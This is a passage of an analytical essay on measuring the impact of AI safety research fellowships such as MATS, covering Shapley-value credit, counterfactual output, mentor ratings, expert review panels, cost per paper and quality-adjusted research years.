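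These answers work, but they require the decision-maker to know what everyone else will do. Someone who knows that can compare the total results of each option, as Parfit recommended, without calculating shares. Shapley values are more useful when the others haven't decided yet, or when the same funders meet repeatedly and adjust to each other's choices. In those cases, a funder who always waits for others to pay first may gain credit once but damage cooperation later.

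*Shapley values an introductory example* uses a card game to show that shares that sum to the team's total avoid double counting. This advantage is better supported than the claim in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that the Shapley value is the "indisputably correct" approach when people cooperate. That claim is too strong as advice about decisions, because a simple application easily goes wrong.

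### Matching the figure to the decision

For most decisions about a fellowship, the useful comparison is between total output under each option. The table uses the same invented project.

| Decision | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should a funder keep the program open? | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 papers |
| Should the mentor take part? | 1 − (0.2 + 0.4) | 0.4 papers |
| Should the fellow take part? | 1 − (0.4 + 0.1) | 0.5 papers |
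| How much should the program contribute to a field-wide total? | Shapley share | 0.15 papers |

The benefit of persuading the mentor to join is half the removal credit of 0.8. Removal credit compares the project with a world in which the mentor doesn't exist, but a mentor who declines can still do other research. In this example, that research is worth 0.4 papers, and the fellow and program would produce another 0.2 without the mentor, so the project's one paper is a net gain of 0.4.

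The funder's result also assumes that nobody else would have paid for the program. If another funder would have covered the whole cost, the first funder's money made no difference to this project, and its effect was whatever the second funder did with the money it saved.

An employer deciding whether to hire the fellow would learn more from a contribution statement, the fellow's code or a conversation with the mentor than from any of these numbers.

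Multiplying a program's Shapley share by its counterfactual share (the proportion of its output that would not exist without it) is an error. The Shapley share is already lower because of what the fellow and mentor could have done without the program, so multiplying discounts for their alternatives twice. Suppose the Shapley share is 15% and the counterfactual share is 40%. For 100 papers, closing the program would mean 40 fewer papers, and a report that divides credit among all the parties should credit the program with 15. Multiplying the shares gives 6 papers, which measures neither the loss from closing the program nor its share of the credit.

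Multiplying a fractional count by a counterfactual share also usually gives a misleading result. If one of five authors was a fellow and there is a 40% chance that the paper would not exist without the program, the expected loss from closing the program is 0.4 papers. Multiplying that by the fellow's one-fifth share gives 0.08, which is too low because the other four authors' work would be lost too.

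### Mentors' time

One of Ryan Kidd's objections to randomizing admission was that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. He describes training a researcher as a long process that often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, he wrote that many of those it rejected were already very capable researchers or engineers.

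If that is right, fellows are easier to replace than the example assumes. Suppose the program would otherwise give this fellow's place to another applicant, who would produce 0.9 papers with the same mentor. The fellow's removal credit then falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The Shapley shares become 0.13 for the fellow, 0.63 for the mentor and 0.23 for the program.

Sempere has a simpler version of this argument, in which several equally good applicants compete for one job. He gives the employer about 86% of the credit and each of seven applicants 2.4%, but those are the figures for six applicants. With seven, the employer gets 87.5% and each applicant 1.8%. The employer's share with *n* applicants is *n*/(*n* + 1). A mentor with one place and many equally good applicants would therefore get almost all the credit, even if the successful applicant did nearly all the work. This is a reasonable measure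 of scarcity, but few people would consider it a fair way to decide first authorship.

Because mentors are scarce, it also matters what they would otherwise have done. A mentor who spends three hours a week with a fellow for 12 weeks gives up 36 hours. If the mentor normally writes two papers in a 1,900-hour year, those hours would have produced about 0.04 papers. But if the mentor would have supervised a junior colleague instead, the fellowship might displace most of that colleague's paper. The example's figure of 0.4 papers would be far too high in the first case but plausible in the second.

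The program's own effect depends on whether it created the partnership. In the example, the fellow and mentor would produce 0.5 papers working separately. Suppose they would produce 0.9 working together without the program's money and support.

| Without the program | F and M produce | Program adds | Program's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would never have worked together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
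| They would have had a 25% chance of working together | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| They had already agreed to work together | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the program has recruited a mentor who would not otherwise have supervised this fellow. In the bottom row, it has mostly added its name to a project that was about to happen. The two projects would look the same on a publication list.

The right row for MATS is probably near the top for many fellows. Kidd thinks the relevant alternative is for a junior researcher to find funding, move to a research hub and end up "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails". Few busy researchers answer such emails by offering months of supervision. But some fellows already have a connection to their mentor when they arrive, and some projects start before the program does, as with the AI Safety Camp students who helped Abram Demski revise his paper.

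A program could find out by asking each mentor, before the cohort begins, whether the project has already started and whom they would otherwise supervise. The answers would still be guesses, but mentors would make them before knowing how the project turned out.

### Works that several organizations claim

Author lists and acknowledgments can show whether an organization had a real connection to a paper, and sometimes how large that connection was, but they rarely show whether the paper depended on the organization.

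*Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies whether removing dangerous material from training data can make openly released models harder to misuse. The fellow's testimonial described earlier credits ERA with a large effect on the project. *Deep Ignorance* confirms a connection in its acknowledgments, which list ERA as a source of partial financial support for one researcher, Kyle O'Brien. It also credits Jai Patel, whom ERA lists among its alumni, with coordinating the collaboration between EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

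The same acknowledgments credit the cloud company CoreWeave with donating the processors that let the team develop its filters. A separate computing cluster, Isambard, made another set of experiments possible. ERA, EleutherAI, the UK institute and the computing providers could therefore all reasonably claim to have been important.

ERA's claim to credit is best supported for how the work reached its audience. The fellow says that advice from ERA encouraged a focus on showing the work to people at leading AI companies. Such outreach could matter more than another paper, but it would not raise a publication count. Nothing in the testimonial or the acknowledgments suggests that *Deep Ignorance* would not have existed without ERA.

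Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other models for misbehavior, has a similar mix of connections. Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues used it to test 14 leading models. Anthropic released the tool, and MATS lists it on its website, marking only Isha Gupta as a fellow among the eight authors. But MATS also lists the first author, Kai Fronsdal, as a fellow on a different paper from summer 2024. Another author, Sara Price, is also a MATS alumna.

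| Whom MATS counts on Petri | Fractional | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta only | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Gupta and Fronsdal | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Gupta, Fronsdal and Price | 0.38 | 0.60 |

MATS's narrow marking is the more cautious choice, and probably the right one if Fronsdal and Price worked on Petri after their fellowships. The entry doesn't describe Gupta's work or give its dates, so it isn't evidence of how much MATS contributed to Petri.

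The claim about an ICML 2024 best paper is the weakest of these, at least for the summer 2024 cohort that MATS credits. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) was public in February 2024, so fellows who started in summer 2024 could at most have helped with late revisions. The paper is also on the summer 2023 list.

There is probably an innocent explanation, which may be that MATS credited the debate paper to the wrong one of Dan Valentine's cohorts. Valentine, who co-wrote the paper, is listed as a fellow on another paper on the summer 2024 page, though the summer 2023 cohort fits the debate paper's dates much better. The program's connection to the paper looks genuine, but a reader judging the summer 2024 cohort should leave the award out.

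The sycophancy paper is a better model for stating a program's contribution. Sharma and colleagues thank MATS for funding Tong "for part of the project", and separately thank a British doctoral training center for supporting Sharma, OpenAI for access to its models and Open Philanthropy for funding computing. If MATS paid for half of Tong's time, the program's fractional share would be half of 1/19, or 0.026 papers. That figure still undervalues Tong's work, but readers can see how the evaluator reached it.

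Programs could make such statements more useful by saying what support they provided and when. For Petri, MATS could explain in a sentence or two when Gupta joined the project and whether Fronsdal worked on it as a fellow.

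## Expert judgement, unpublished work and cost

Dividing the credit for a paper doesn't show whether the paper is good, and it leaves out work that never became a paper. A program can instead ask experts to judge the work or the fellow. MATS already collects mentors' ratings of fellows and reviewers' scores for research plans. It could also pay outside experts to read finished work without knowing who wrote it.

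### Mentors' ratings

MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to the program's aims). MATS averages the four scores into one rating out of 10. The table combines results from MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* and *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*. SRP and FRP are the research plans.

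| Cohort | Fellows rated | Variance explained by one factor | Mean rating | Rated 8 or higher | Correlation between plan score and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 62% | 7.20 | 22% | not covered |
| 7 | 76 | 60% | 7.34 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 8 | 106 | 66% | 7.16 | 25% | 0.11 |
| 9 | 93 | 69% | 7.52 | 40% | 0.06 |

MATS tested whether the four scores measure different things by finding the single weighted combination that explains the most variation among fellows. This combination explains 60–69% of the variation, compared with 25% if the scores were unrelated, which implies that pairs of scores correlate at about 0.5 on average.

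MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's good impression of a fellow raises every score. But fellows who know more about AI safety may also be better at research, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations. MATS could test this with fellows who had more than one evaluator. If one mentor's score for domain skill predicts another mentor's score for research execution, the halo effect can't be the whole explanation.

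The ratings may also contain more than a general impression. If everything else were noise, the other three factors would each explain about 10–13% of the variance, but the largest of them explains 21–23% in every cohort. MATS advises against interpreting this factor, which is sensible with such small samples, but noise would be unlikely to produce one so large in all four cohorts.

Mean ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5, and MATS sees no clear change in quality. But the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% to 40% between cohorts 8 and 9. The increase is about 2.3 standard errors, so it probably wasn't just luck, but changes in the mentors or in how the scale was used could explain it.

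A mentor who compares each fellow with previous ones may keep giving 7s while the whole group improves, so stable ratings don't show that fellows' quality stayed the same. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so most mentors rate only one or two people, and an analyst can't tell whether a low rating reflects a strict mentor or a weak fellow. Mentors also chose these fellows and often write papers with them, which gives them reasons to rate generously.

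An average also doesn't show how much a few exceptional people contributed. In a discussion of its summer 2023 program, MATS found it plausible that the top one to five scholars produced most of the impact.

### Scored research plans

For the winter 2023–24 program, MATS had alumni grade the fellows' research plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. In later cohorts, plan scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings. The correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over three cohorts, but each cohort had only 72 to 98 fellows, so chance could easily explain the decline.

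Plan scores were even worse at predicting publications, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08. The cohort 9 result means little because few of its fellows had published yet, but the other two are more informative. Plan reviews help decide who gets an extension, so even an arbitrary score might correlate slightly with publication.

MATS suggests that reviewers and mentors may value different things. A plan could score well because it addresses an important risk, even if its author turns out to be slow at running experiments. MATS recommends keeping the plans because writing one helps the fellow, but advises against using the score in place of a mentor's rating.

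### What a blind panel would need

Ryan Kidd has suggested that a panel of experts could assess fellows' research at the end of the program. MATS already uses expert scores to choose mentors. For winter 2024–25, advisers scored prospective mentors out of 10, and MATS set cutoffs at 5 and 7, partly to fit the 80 scholars it wanted to accept.

The number of readers a panel needs depends on how well they agree. If two readers' scores correlate at *r*, the average of *k* readers has this reliability, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another *k* readers:

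reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At NeurIPS 2014, two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. If each average came from three reviewers, two individual reviewers would correlate at only 0.29. At that level of agreement, averaging five readers' scores would give a reliability of 0.67, and averaging ten would give 0.80.

Comparing two groups of papers requires fewer readers per paper than ranking individual papers. Each row below uses 120 readings per group and the same 80% power as before. The last column is in standard deviations of a single reader's scores.

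| Papers per group | Readers per paper | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.36 |

Three readers for each of 40 papers in each group is a reasonable compromise, since one reader per paper gives no measure of agreement. The two groups would need 240 readings, which would cost $48,000 if each took two hours at $100 an hour.

The most useful comparison is with work by near-miss applicants from the same round. The panel should sample projects at random from all the fellows and near-miss applicants, including projects that produced only a draft. Otherwise a program could look good by publishing only its best work. Someone would have to remove names and acknowledgments before the panel reads the projects. Panelists will still recognize some papers because the field is small, so they should report which ones, and the analyst should check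 whether the result holds without those papers.

Low agreement may also reflect real disputes about what matters. Kidd points out that AI safety researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's preferences, has helped or harmed safety. Averaging a 9 and a 2 for a paper on this method would hide the disagreement, so a panel should publish the spread of scores as well as the mean. Scoring correctness and importance separately would also help.

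### The three-works proposal

In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (November 2026) reported a proposal by a group of theoretical computer science faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

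AI is the immediate reason for the proposal. Stephen Turner's *What Counts as Impact?* (2026) quotes the biologist Ran Blekhman's view that people can now easily generate a plausible paper without doing any research. But Fortnow thinks the problem predates AI, because researchers were already dividing their work into the smallest publishable pieces. Limiting the number of papers also doesn't guarantee anyone reads them. As a department chair, Fortnow asked candidates for a single paper and isn't sure the committee always read it.

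Judging researchers on a few selected papers has precedents. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes European hiring committees that ask for three papers, and says that the main German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few selected publications. However, only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for used this approach.

An employer who follows this rule has little use for a program's total number of publications. They would rate a fellow with one excellent paper and two decent ones at least as highly as a fellow with eight decent ones, so programs should help fellows finish one good paper before starting another. Programs could also publish the work that each fellow considers their best, since employers would learn more from it than from "215+ research publications".

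A funder comparing programs shouldn't copy the rule directly, because large programs have more works to choose from. If one work in 20 is excellent, a program with 100 works has an 88% chance of having at least three excellent ones, compared with 8% for an equally good program with 20 works. A funder could ask for three chosen works and ten picked at random, to see both the best and the typical work.

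Limits on submissions can also affect fellows through their mentors. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) describes a limit of five submissions per author at STOC, a leading theory conference, and warns that it might hurt students with active advisers. Under such a limit, a mentor who wrote one paper with each of six fellows could not submit all six to the same conference.

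### Valuable work that a publication count misses

Some useful work can't appear on a publication list, and some never needed to:

- A researcher at an AI company may improve how it tests its models, but the company may keep the method confidential.
- A policy fellow may persuade officials to change a draft rule in a private meeting.
- Engineers may use a fellow's software every day without citing it.
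- A failed experiment may save another team weeks of work after one conversation.
- A former fellow may start an organization that employs other researchers for years.

New organizations could be worth more than everything else on this list. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. One of these startups, Timaeus, received $143,000 in August 2023 through Manifund's regranting program, in which individuals choose the grants. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant.

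The $160 million shows that a major funder was very confident in the merged organization, but funding is an input to research, not a result. MATS can't claim all the credit for the money either, since one founder thought the program had mainly accelerated the research agenda. Manifund was judging one of its own successes, and Kidd was among the people who had chosen to fund it.

Programs could document some unpublished work by asking managers or officials, in confidence, what the fellow did, whether anyone used the work, and what they would have done without it. This would be slow, but a funder would learn more about a policy program from 20 such interviews than from its paper count.

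### People as the main product

MATS describes itself as an educational nonprofit, and its stated mission is to relieve a shortage of people in AI safety research. If training is the main product, a program can succeed even when a fellow's first project fails. MATS also calls publication a narrow outcome in its analysis.

The argument is sound, but counting people is no easier than counting papers. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Thomas-Walters notes that a placement adds a researcher to the field only if the fellow wouldn't have joined it anyway and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. She also cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026, when the field may have a greater shortage of senior mentors and managers than of junior researchers. If so, training another junior researcher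 is less valuable than the argument assumes.

Some jobs may work against a program's aims. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found three people working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

Papers are a fair proxy for trained researchers when the fellow did most of the work, wants a job in which researchers publish, and has had time to finish the paper. MATS found that over 60% of scholars in its winter 2023–24 program still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, so a paper was part of what those scholars needed from the program.

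Paper counts are a poor measure of a fellowship's success when fellows find jobs before they publish. If an AI company hired a fellow who then abandoned a half-finished paper, the fellow would be counted as a failure. In the 2025 alumni survey, 12 of the 33 respondents from cohort 8 had published, but MATS's table implies that 32 of them worked at AI safety organizations. The employment figures may be too high, since successful alumni were more likely to respond and MATS's commentary gives lower figures than its table. Papers are an even worse measure for the founding and field-building track that MATS launched in autumn 2026.

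The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Better skills got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true if the last three are combined. A paper can be evidence of skills but is weak evidence of connections. A program could test publication as a proxy by comparing fellows whose mentors rated them similarly and checking whether those who published were more likely to be doing research two years later.

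### Cost per listed paper

MATS's spending is harder to establish than its paper count. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a summary of the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing, lists expenses of $2.9 million. That may not cover the whole program, because Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* describes another $2,381,609 that went to a separate organization for cohorts 6 and 7.

MATS has also put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which fits its summer 2026 terms of a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, plus housing, meals and travel. The extension phase costs more, with six months of stipend and compute coming to $94,080 on the autumn 2026 terms. If three quarters of fellows continue, the extension adds an average of about $70,600 across all fellows.

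| Basis | Cost | Works | Cost per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 filing | $2.9 million | 33 | $88,000 |
| 2024 filing plus the separate grants | $5.3 million | 33 | $161,000 |
| One more fellow, main program | $40,800 | 0.34 | $121,000 |
| One more fellow, with average extension | $111,400 | 0.34 | $331,000 |

The 33 works are the yearly average of the 115 that MATS reported for its first three and a half years, and the 0.34 is the January 2026 rate of works per fellow. The second row is probably too high for 2024, because part of the grant money was for a cohort that ran in 2025. The last row assumes that fellows use all their compute. None of the rows includes mentors' salaries.

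MATS has since grown. Its *Financial Transparency* lists at least $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. Those donations may pay for several years of work, so dividing them by one year's papers could overstate the cost per paper.

Discounting for counterfactual output raises the cost per paper. If 40% of the works wouldn't exist without the program, the $121,000 estimate becomes $303,000 per additional work. If the program instead gets 15% of the credit, as in the earlier Shapley example, each credited work costs $809,000. Applying both discounts, which would give $2 million, is the double-discounting error explained earlier.

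All these estimates count the entire budget as the cost of producing papers and none of it as the cost of training people. Arb's estimates of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher at AI Safety Camp count it all as the cost of training. Adding the value of papers to the value of new researchers requires a common unit.

### Quality-adjusted research years

Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) proposes the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less:

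QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) d*t*

The integral covers a 60-year career. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work relative to a research scientist's (0.1 for a PhD student, for example). A program's benefit is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

One worked estimate is for paying a talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that a particular cue triggers in a model. Assuming the scientist is 10 times as able as average, trojans research is 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and the scientist would otherwise work on something irrelevant, the year is worth 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. The other adjustments reduce this to 84, or about 170 per $1 million.

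The same model assigns 150 QARYs to a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, almost twice as many as to the scientist's year of research. The event cost about $15 per person, and the model assumes that it slightly changed what many researchers worked on for years afterward. The precise estimate is hard to believe, but it shows how a tiny effect on careers can outweigh a year of excellent research. The Center for AI Safety itself cautions that such events don't scale well.

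The results are most sensitive to assumptions about relevance. Switching between two plausible views about which topics matter can change the result more than a thousandfold. The time discount, which makes research done next year worth 20% less than research done now, has a large effect on absolute figures but hardly changes the ranking of these programs.

The method can be applied to fellowships, although the estimates don't cover them. Suppose a fellow, valued like a PhD student, spends 12 weeks on a topic with a relevance of 10 instead of an irrelevant one. That is worth 0.24 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.24 QARYs. Suppose the program also raises the chance that the fellow spends the next ten years on such topics by five percentage points. With the 20% discount and the model's value of 0.67 for a PhD student after graduation, that adds about 1.3 QARYs.

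About 85% of the benefit in this example comes from the change in career, which supports the argument that people are the main product. At $40,800 per fellow, the program produces about 39 QARYs per $1 million, or about 390 with a relevance of 100. But the career benefit is proportional to the five percentage points, which are a guess. The Center for AI Safety recommends replacing such guesses with a comparison of participants' research records before and after a program, alongside a control group.

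### Coefficient Giving's private evaluations

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, may already have better evidence about MATS than anyone has published. In his exchange with Thomas-Walters, Kidd wrote that it had investigated the program's impact several times in great detail but had never shared the investigations publicly. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation it advises, account for about $20 million of the $20.9 million in funding that MATS lists for 2025.

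Kidd argued that an independent evaluation wouldn't necessarily be better. In his view, judging AI safety programs requires detailed knowledge of new research and of how AI might develop, and Coefficient Giving employs most of the leading grantmakers who have it. Nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and simple measures such as papers and placements may mislead an evaluator who lacks that knowledge. He later clarified that he would prefer a capable independent team, and would fund one if MATS didn't have a conflict of interest, but thought it would be hard to hire.

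Critics replied that understanding AI safety and measuring a program's effects are different skills, and that few AI safety experts have trained in the second. A grantmaker can also reasonably decide that MATS is the best available use of its money without knowing how many fellows would have succeeded anyway.

One advantage of private evaluation is access to confidential information. A manager at an AI company might tell a funder frankly how good a former fellow is, or describe work that the company won't publish. Publishing evaluations in full could make such people less candid and embarrass fellows and mentors.

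But the case for publishing at least part of the evaluations is stronger. Other donors could use them, applicants could judge whether a program is worth their time, other programs could learn from the methods, and outsiders could check for mistakes. At present the public has only a grantee's word that the evaluations are good. Kidd may be right, but nobody outside can tell whether the evaluators compared fellows with rejected applicants.

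Since the analysis already exists, publishing a summary would take little work. Coefficient Giving could leave out names and private comments but state which outcomes it measured, what it compared them with and how much of MATS's estimated benefit came from papers, careers and new organizations. It has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how its career grantees track their outcomes, and a summary of its MATS analysis would be a good first example.
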